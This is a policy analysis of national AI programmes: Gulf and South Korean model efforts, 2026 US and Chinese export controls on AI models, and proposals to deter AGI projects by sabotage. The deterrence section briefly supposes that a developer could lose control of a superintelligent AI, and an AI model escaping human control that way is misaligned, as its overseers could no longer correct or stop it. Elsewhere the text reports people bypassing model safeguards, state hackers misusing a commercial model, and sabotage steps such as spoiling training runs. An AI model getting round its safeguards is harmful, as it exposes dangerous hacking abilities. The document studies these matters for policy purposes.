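The UAE passes the training test with Falcon and K2 Think V2, and Saudi Arabia passes it narrowly with one small version of ALLaM. Both states fail the spending test as developers, although the Gulf states have the money. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investors, put 12.9 billion dollars into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, slightly more than the 12.5 billion a year that the test requires. But the money went into assets around the world, and buying a stake in an American company or a French data centre does not train an Emirati model. Falcon 180B used about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost 14 to 21 million dollars at the rental price used for Mistral's run. The UAE could pass the spending test if it redirected a share of what it already invests.

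The UAE and Saudi Arabia come closer to meeting the reaction test than India and Pakistan do, but they are competing over data centres. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf Arab states, calls the investments too large to dismiss as prestige projects and sees "a regional competition to host the infrastructure". *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that the two countries are weakening their position against the same American suppliers by building separate data centres, although the Gulf's oil producers have at times bargained together through OPEC.

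It is much harder to show that either state spends more because of the other. Humain's goal of more than 6 gigawatts looks like an attempt to outdo the Emirati 5, but both states made their big announcements during the same presidential tour in May 2025. Diversifying away from oil would be reason enough for either to build. Humain has also said it will sign up customers before it builds and use their contracts to raise money. If it keeps to that policy, its capacity will depend on demand from companies such as Nebius rather than on Abu Dhabi's plans.

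Competition for tenants also works differently from an arms race. If Pakistan gave up its drones, India would need fewer. But if the UAE abandoned its campus, some of its customers would look for another site with cheap power, and Humain would have a reason to build more. A rival's programme can also reduce a state's spending by taking the best tenants first.

Iran is the neighbour that has demonstrably changed Emirati plans, though it hosts no comparable computing. Reuters reports that officials began their review soon after the first Iranian missiles and drones arrived, and the review has led them to consider spending on concrete, interceptors and backup power, none of which adds computing.

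## South Korea's contest to train a national model

South Korea spends public money on training large general-purpose models from scratch, which the Gulf states now do only on a small scale. It also faces a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour. If fear of a regional rival ever leads states to train such models, it is likely to do so in South Korea.

### The teams and the cuts

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 as an elimination contest. It chose five teams from 15 applicants, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The team leaders were the internet company Naver's cloud arm, the phone operator SK Telecom, the LG group's research arm, the games company offshoot NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The target was about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models, and the prize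 was the use of government-owned chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*.

The ministry has promised each of the two eventual winners a modest prize, the use of 1,000 chips for all of 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). At the rental price used for Mistral's run, each prize is worth 18 to 26 million dollars, or about 0.2 per cent of what the spending test requires. SK Telecom used about 1,000 chips to train its first entry, the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Elite Team's AI Model Surpasses DeepSeek*.

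Judges award up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' opinions. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, and later added the start-up Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif, leaving LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. It plans to choose the final two in February 2027.

Motif formally objected to its elimination because its model had the best benchmark score of the four (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). That score came from Artificial Analysis and counted for only 25 of the 100 points (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). LG did worst on the benchmarks but came first with the experts and the public. The ministry defended its weighting. Dropping the model with the best benchmark score is reasonable if the aim is to find a model that Korean offices and factories will use, but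 odd if the aim is to get within 5 per cent of the frontier.

### Whose weights count

Unlike many national projects, South Korea's contest bars models built on another developer's weights. In January 2026, critics accused two teams of breaking this rule.

On 1 January Ko, the chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, was a 96.8 per cent similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights. These are a small set of weights used in a step that keeps the values inside a model within a steady range.

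Engineers usually compare two models' weights by cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Most of a model's weights scatter around zero, so two unrelated models score close to 0 and a high score is strong evidence of copying. But LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and close together, so even unrelated models can score high on them. If two unrelated lists each have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, their similarity will be about m²/(m² + s²). With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that comes to 0.96.

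Sionic AI later accepted this problem with its method. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that the shared average can inflate the score, so even 0.99 means little until someone has compared other pairs of models in the same way.

Upstage had better evidence. The day after the accusation, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed about 70 people from industry and government the model's training logs and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A model that starts from random weights predicts almost at random at first and improves gradually, whereas one built on GLM would do well from the beginning. According to Digital Today, Kim argued that a developer training a model from scratch may borrow architectural ideas or the style of the code that runs it, but not trained weights. Upstage stayed in the contest.

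Naver had a weaker case. Its entry could interpret pictures using a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers a language model can process. An analysis found the encoder 99.51 per cent similar to the one in Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver then admitted that it came from Alibaba, according to *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026).

The ministry ruled on 15 January that Naver had not met the requirement of "designing and training from scratch". On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, according to Asia Business Daily. Naver replied that it had its own encoder, but the ministry said the explanation came too late to count. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says that Naver fine-tuned some of Qwen's weights, while The Investor says it used Qwen's encoder with the weights frozen.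 Unchanged weights ought to match exactly, so the 99.51 per cent match fits the first account slightly better, though converting weights between number formats can also cause small differences.

The ministry required open-source parts to be "free from external control and interference", as Asia Business Daily quotes it. That is a doubtful reason to exclude a file Naver had already downloaded, since Alibaba cannot switch it off. Critics worried that Alibaba might change the licence for future versions. The ruling makes more sense as a way to ensure that Korean engineers learn to build every part themselves.

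The surviving teams reuse weights from their own earlier models. LG made K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging its previous model to more than three times the size, and Upstage reused 2.3 per cent of Solar Open 1's weights in Solar Open2. Both models still pass the training test. Comparing weights would not reveal distillation from a foreign model, so the judges would have to examine the training data to rule that out.

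### Distance from the frontier

The table lists each model's total parameters, taken from the developers' and Artificial Analysis' model pages, and its scores on two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. The August column combines scores from Lee, Edaily and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*. The December column comes from ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays a report from the Korean trade paper The Elec. The December version uses different and harder tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

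| Model | Parameters | August 2026 (version 4.1.1) | December 2026 (version 5.0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (eliminated) | 314 billion | 47 | – |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | – | 42 | 14 |
| Solar Open2 (Upstage's entry) | 250 billion | 37 | – |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 692 billion | 35 | 9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 billion | 31 | 8 (listed as K-EXAONE) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 60 | – |
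| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, the leader) | – | – | 66 |

In August the three surviving entries scored 52 to 62 per cent of Kimi K3's score, and anyone could download Kimi K3. In December the Korean models scored 12 to 21 per cent of the leader's score. The two largest Korean entries scored lowest in both months, so size is not the main problem. A.X K2 scored 9, well below the median of 23 for open-weight models in its size class, according to Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*.

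South Korea still has a fair claim to third place. Edaily reports that Artificial Analysis ranked the country behind the United States and China in August, based on Motif and Upstage. Mistral Large 4 came out after that ranking.

LG has since released K-EXAONE 2.5, which it says is over 70 per cent better than its July model across 24 benchmarks. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, rose from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks, according to 이 in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. That puts it level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter model than DeepSeek's best. LG ran the tests itself, and such a steep rise on one benchmark may mean it trained for that kind of task. LG promises a model with "frontier-level performance" by January 2027.

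The government plans to launch AI for Everyone, a free public service, on 15 December 2026. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). ITHome quotes an industry source who wants the government to name the foreign models and the method behind that figure. The rules let operators use foreign models for up to a fifth of the service, so its quality may partly reflect American or Chinese work.

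### A larger programme after Mythos

The ministry has in effect conceded that the contest will not reach the frontier. Its second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that the gap had widened since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. In May and June, the ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale.

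South Korea plans a separate frontier programme, due to start in early 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment if the National Assembly approves it. Nam reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. The chip budget works out to about $290,000 a chip, three times Leicht's price for an installed chip of the previous generation, so it probably covers more than the chips.

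Companies that join must match the state's money, which would bring the total to about 7 billion dollars. If they spent it all in a year, it would be more than half of what the spending test requires. No other regional state in these cases has come as close with a training programme. At the modest speed assumed for the Abu Dhabi chips, 10,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about four months, enough for a South Korean developer to cross Schwab and colleagues' threshold. But 10,000 chips are only a three-hundredth of Leicht's benchmark, and the frontier will have advanced by the time they are running. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University makes the same objection in Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), and wants the government to define its goal before it starts.

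### Stated motives, and North Korea's place in them

The contest officially aims to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on others, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Bae told the National Assembly that the contest should also spread AI through industry and the public sector. SK Telecom (2025) presented its first entry as a step towards making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

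A ministry that only wanted a model with good Korean could download a Chinese one, so the case for a national model rests on control and on keeping engineers in practice. In the results that LG published with K-EXAONE 2.0, three Chinese open-weight families (Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek) scored 75.8 to 80.5 on a test of professional knowledge in Korean, against 69.1 for LG's model. LG's model had its clearest lead on two safety tests.

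The frontier programme has an explicit security motive. The ministry said that it would address "national security needs", and Bae mentioned cybersecurity threats, but neither named North Korea. Officials instead cite the release of Mythos and the growing scale of foreign competitors, and the benchmark for the new model is China's leading open-weight systems. South Korea therefore raised its budget in response to another country's model, which is the kind of evidence the reaction test requires, but that model was American. Internal planning papers would be stronger evidence than these public statements, and North Korea might feature more in them.

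North Korea probably matters more to a smaller project to build a cybersecurity model. In September 2026 the ministry chose a Naver-led group to build it with up to 256 Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). One member, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, runs the country's reactors and was hacked in 2014, an attack that South Korean prosecutors blamed on North Korea. However, the ministry's stated reason for the project is the growing cyber risk from AI in general.

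### The two Koreas' military AI

The armed forces are pursuing AI applications in direct response to North Korea. The defence ministry's 2023 reform plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, set out to build AI-enabled crewed and uncrewed forces, citing North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles as well as a shrinking supply of conscripts. The military created a drone command in September 2023, nine months after North Korean drones flew into the airspace around Seoul.

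The national models have some connection to defence. Upstage planned to work on defence and manufacturing with the Korean company MakinaRocks, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*, and a report by Yun (2026) lists defence among the intended uses of A.X K2. Both are plans for commercial products and do not show that a military unit relies on either model.

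Much less is certain about North Korea, because most of the evidence comes from its own journals and state media. In a 2024 study for 38 North, Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used these sources to describe an AI research institute founded in 2013 and work on wargame simulations and reactor safety. He also found joint research with scholars in China, and thought sanctions had probably limited the North's access to hardware. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that it said used AI. Photographs of a drone hitting a target do not show what guided it, so this claim is as hard to confirm as Iran's about the Arash-2.

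The best-documented North Korean use of AI involves rented American models. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in February 2024 that they had closed accounts a North Korean hacking group had used to research experts on North Korea and draft phishing messages. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies under false identities, earning money for the government.

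A frontier programme is far beyond North Korea's means. South Korea's central bank estimated the North's economy at a little over 30 billion dollars in 2024, about a quarter of one year's spending on Leicht's programme. Even the minimum for the spending test would take more than a third of the North's economy.

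## The 2026 American and Chinese controls on exporting models

South Korean officials planned their frontier programme after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. Two months later, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos without a licence, and in October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring licences to export China's largest models. Most of the states in these cases rent American models, download Chinese ones or do both, so their main sources looked less dependable by the end of the year. A government that fears a cut-off could train its own frontier model, keep copies of the models it already has, or build its software so that it can change suppliers quickly.

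### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which officials use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first having to publish a rule. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models, including foreigners living in the United States, some of whom worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

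A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos, the more specialised model. Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown. The government has since removed the controls, according to *Open or Closed*, a programme by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

Accounts of the reason for the controls differ. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write attack code. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, begins with an executive order of 2 June that asked American developers to submit new models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release. Anthropic released Fable without submitting it, and the brief describes the controls as the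 government's response. Both accounts could be true. Neither blames a foreign government, so on either account no foreign government could have kept its access by behaving better.

The order was also legally new. American export controls had covered advanced chips for China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sorted countries into three tiers with 18 close allies at the top. The Trump administration withdrew that framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Chips and weights can be sent across a border, but in June 2026 the government applied the same body of law to people using a model remotely while its weights stayed with Anthropic. Lawyers had not generally counted a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. According to the legal commentary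 that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, nobody had enforced export controls against access to a running model before.

The department needed no new legislation because the 2018 export control act was still in force. It published no criteria, so foreign ministries cannot predict which models or customers a future order would cover. Woodward and Rogoyski report that other leading American developers have since agreed to let the government approve or reject customers for their most advanced systems.

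For regional rivals, the exemption for trusted partners matters more than the shutdown, because selective access can give one side a frontier model that the other lacks, while a shutdown takes the model from both. Israel would probably have a better chance of an exemption than most of its neighbours. Washington could also attach conditions, as it did when the UAE gave up Chinese partnerships for American chips. But restrictions by nationality are hard to enforce account by account. The Iran-linked operators who tracked American warships with Claude had already disguised where they were connecting from, so a future order might cut off a ministry that follows the rules and miss its enemy's hackers.

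American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a commercial reason to resist long cut-offs. That may partly explain why this one was short, but it did not prevent the cut-off.

### The Chinese draft of October 2026

By July, Beijing was considering its own limits. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring their public release.

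The ministry's proposal of 16 October, made jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, was milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, lists the AI items that would be banned outright. They include software that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical systems, models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems.

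Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any other large model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain abilities. The ministry says that most AI technologies would remain free to export.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, checked which models would meet each test. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four models, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, had more than 2 trillion parameters, so they would meet the test of total size but not the test of computing. China is short of computing power, so its developers favour designs that use only a small part of the model for each token, which keeps the operation count low. By the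 rule of thumb used for Sarvam 105B, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 160 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations, compared with the 12 trillion Sarvam used.

The top-ten test is the vaguest, because the ministries name no ranking body and their criteria include safety, training efficiency and worldwide usage as well as performance. The usage criterion alone could cover the Chinese models that foreigners depend on most. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, attracts customers who shop around on price, so the share among governments and large companies is probably lower.

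How a foreign user gets the model would matter as much as which model it is. The table combines Akin's summary with The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| How a foreign user gets a Chinese model that meets a test | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the provider's programming interface, app or website | No licence |
| By running weights that are already public | No licence |
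| By downloading new weights that the developer publishes openly | Licence, with an automatic procedure |
| From a data centre abroad that the Chinese provider owns | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On the user's own machines, by private agreement with the developer | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says the controls are meant to stop malicious groups from attacking critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* questions whether safety explains the whole list. The draft also covers chip design and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, which carry no obvious risk of misuse. It requires a licence for model weights but lets foreigners use a Chinese company's interface, which keeps them dependent on that company.

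A state that wanted to stop downloading Chinese models and train a rival to them would need to know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and the draft would require a licence to export China's methods for doing this. The draft therefore gives other states a reason to train their own frontier models but makes it harder for them to learn how.

### After the consultation

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final catalogue in the following weeks. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a South Korean law firm's note of 1 December, still describes the scope as something the ministries will settle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also treats the changes as a proposal. Law firms often write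 such notes some time before publishing them, so the two are only fair evidence of the controls' status in December.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first and declare the recipient and end use. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open releases.

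Chinese developers have kept publishing model weights despite the draft rules. On 4 November, during the consultation, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the size limit. ChinaTalk had pointed out that the draft gives developers a reason to publish early, because models already public when the rules take effect stay exempt. The release therefore doesn't show how Beijing will treat models published after that.

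*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance for open-source technology once the exporter files the paperwork. It also cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who says it is unclear what this would mean in practice and that compliance could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies.

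China also has diplomatic reasons to keep its models available. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a 2025 plan by China's cabinet that promises to help developing countries strengthen their AI. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, because officials could start refusing an automatic licence during a crisis without writing a new rule. CNAS's October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

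### What a stored copy is worth

Neither government can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the code, and Washington had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000.

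Storing a model costs little, since even Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive. A government also needs the chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national installation for sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what the spending test requires.

A stored copy of a model loses value as other models improve. AISI found that the best open model in June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If Chinese developers stopped publishing open models and nobody replaced them, a state relying on a stored copy of that model would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later. That lag would matter far more for cyber defence than for paperwork, so fear of a cut-off is a better reason to train frontier models for cyber operations than for most other military work.

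Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries using open-weight models depend on their supplier for the next release. She compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries, which led them to adopt the rest of the Chinese system. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI service in 2025 that turned out to be DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has also pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan, and engineers there may then find it easiest to keep using Chinese tools. Sharma concedes that the dependence is still shallow, because a ministry that can rebuild its system on an American model in three months can switch at any time.

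Washington could also restrict access to Chinese weights. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, American officials reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many foreigners get these models from American platforms such as Hugging Face. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, and notes that Congress has so far restricted only what the government buys. But a state without its own copy of a Chinese model could still lose access to it because of an American decision. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained and the machines to run them.

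### Who trained, who stored and who switched

In late June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted Saif Khan, a former American official, who heard "many more calls now for AI sovereignty" and expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models. France's president was among those making such calls, warning that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The table shows what some governments and companies did in the following months.

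| Country | Step | When | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Evren, a platform offering 11 open-weight models on Turkish infrastructure | Opened to all in September 2026 | Running copies at home |
| India | Sarvam's Token Factory, with six Chinese models out of eight | November 2026 | Running copies at home |
| Britain | £2 million contract for open-weight models on British infrastructure | December 2026 | Running copies at home |
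| Britain | £3.1 million contract for swapping models in defence systems | December 2026 | Switching |
| South Korea | Frontier programme with 3.5 billion dollars of state money | Planned for early 2027 | Frontier training |

In Türkiye, the June shutdown became an argument for a policy already under way. An opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026) argues that access another country can end overnight "cannot be the sole foundation for critical operations", including defence. It recommends moving sensitive work to open-weight models on an institution's own servers and keeping foreign cloud services for less risky tasks. Evren grew out of a platform that the state's defence procurement agency opened in 2022. The government research centre TÜBİTAK BİLGEM unveiled its Bilge family of Turkish language models on 13 June 2026, a day after the American order, so it must have started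 work on them well before. The shutdown may have increased support for these projects, but they predate it, and none of them involves frontier training.

Indian companies reacted even less. They use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models widely, and Shivam reports that the Chinese draft leaves them unsure about future releases and commercial use. Yet Sarvam opened its service a month after the draft appeared, offering mostly Chinese models. The draft does not threaten copies already running on Indian machines, but it may restrict later versions. Sarvam has another option through the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia set up in March 2026 to develop open frontier models with several companies, including Mistral. Members pool research, data and computing power. This is the closest an Indian developer has come to frontier work, but the coalition began before either government acted, and an American chipmaker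 leads it.

The British contracts are the clearest attempt to make a cut-off harmless. *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announces that Arondite, a British defence company, will extend Cobalt, the software that the Royal Navy, the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade use to coordinate missions. The armed forces should then be able to switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems. This would have helped the Pentagon in 2026, when it had to replace Claude in the middle of a war and officials complained about how much work it took.

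Switching models will still be harder than the announcement suggests. A new model may misread instructions written for the old one, and the ministry would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing unless it kept a second model ready. The other contract, with the company Doubleword, could supply that second model. It gives the government open-weight models on British machines for 18 months and is meant to halve the cost of running them. The Arondite contract costs about a three-thousandth of what the spending test requires each year.

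South Korea is the only case of new frontier training in the table. The evidence that the June order caused it is weak, since the ministry began consulting experts in May. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos since April, so Koreans may have worried both about how capable the model was and about not having it. The June order can only have strengthened the worry about access.

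Half a year is a short time to judge how governments have responded, because they set budgets annually and data centres take years to build. A decision made in the summer of 2026 might not be visible before 2028. CNAS had already found that fear of losing foreign suppliers was behind the spread of national models trained from scratch, but those models are small. A government that fears being cut off wants a model it can always use, and a modest model meets that need.

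### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Those who expect the fear of denial to have a larger effect cite satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building or restoring their own systems, even though GPS was free. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that a supplier state's assurances are never fully credible, even between allies. They think the problem is worse for AI, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government.

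The comparison breaks down on cost. Leicht estimates that one frontier AI programme would cost 125 billion dollars a year, so a single year would probably cost more than all three navigation systems together. A navigation satellite also does the same job throughout a working life of ten years or more, whereas a frontier model is ordinary within two years. Europe could pay for Galileo once and then maintain it, but a state that trained a frontier model in 2027 would have to keep paying to stay at the frontier.

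Governments that wanted independence from GPS also had no equivalent of open weights. They could not copy the American satellites, so they had to build their own system or depend on someone else's. A government worried about relying on Anthropic can download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day. If China ended open-weight releases and no other developer replaced them, governments would face a choice much more like the one they faced with GPS, and the case for building their own models would be stronger.

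Europe's response was slow even in satellite navigation. European ministers approved Galileo in 2002, and it began its first services in 2016. A similar 14-year delay in AI would mean that the first frontier models built in response to the June shutdown appear in about 2040.

India's and Pakistan's choices about satellite navigation are a more useful precedent for regional rivals than the three global systems. India built NavIC, a smaller system designed to cover India and about 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders with seven satellites. Indian accounts often trace it to the 1999 Kargil fighting with Pakistan, when the United States is said to have refused India GPS data. The war made the refusal matter more, so rivalry played a part in India's decision, but India built what it needed for its own region and did not try to match GPS. Pakistan uses China's BeiDou instead. India's small language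 models and Pakistan's imported Chinese weapons follow much the same pattern.

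## Regional states and the deterrence of AGI projects

A government that fears losing access to AI can download a model and keep it, but a stored model would offer little protection if another country built an AI so capable that no army could resist it. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could deter one another from building such an AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

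### How the threat works

Proponents of deterring AGI projects worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. AGI matters to them mainly as the stage at which AI systems could do the research that leads to ASI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the reasoning. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, perhaps including weapons that disarm a nuclear power, and no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. Even a short lead might become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

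Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they also have the means. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Rivals trying to stop an AGI project would begin with spying, then move to covert interference, such as spoiling a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and after that to missile strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds harsher steps, from assassinating researchers to exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a huge area. Hendrycks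 and Khoja want rivals to explain in advance what would provoke each step and to accept inspections.

MAD deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the developer loses its project either way.

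Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims: that China expects an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, that China then sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and the other two at about 60 per cent each, or about 25 per cent for all three. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but the breakdown makes it easy to see which claim fails for other pairs of rivals.

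### Non-proliferation for everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about rival states in general, though their critics usually discuss the United States and China. They pair deterrence with competitiveness and non-proliferation. Non-proliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, who have no data centres to lose and so do not fear sabotage. Governments would track advanced chips to stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. The great powers could cooperate on this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

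A regional state without a large AI project would therefore experience the strategy mostly as chip inspections and refused licences. Part of the plan already looks out of date, because neither Washington nor Beijing can take back the weights of Kimi K3.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives third countries a similar role. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building ASI until researchers know how to control it. The coalition would either bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work. A regional state could accept the leaders' terms but would have little say in setting them.

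### Why India and Pakistan lack a reason to strike

According to Delaney, the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals. For India and Pakistan, however, the argument fails at its first claim, which would require Pakistan to expect an Indian ASI that nobody else could match. India's largest publicly described training run used about 1/140 of the computing power that Schwab and colleagues' study sets as the threshold for a frontier model. If India did build ASI, American or Chinese developers would almost certainly have built it first, so India would have no monopoly.

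Delaney points out that the gap between two states' AI matters, not the date on which either crosses some threshold. India and Pakistan can keep their gap small by downloading the same models. If there were a 5 per cent chance that Pakistan came to expect an Indian monopoly, and Delaney's other two probabilities stayed the same, the chance of the whole sequence would be less than 2 per cent. It would probably be lower still, because sabotage between nuclear-armed neighbours could start a conventional crisis, which both have reason to avoid.

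Regional rivals are willing to sabotage a programme that frightens them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, to stop these states from getting nuclear weapons. None of them was close to leading the world in nuclear technology. A regional AI project could provoke the same response if it seemed likely to produce a weapon that its rivals could not get. At present none does, because rivals can buy better models or download them for free.

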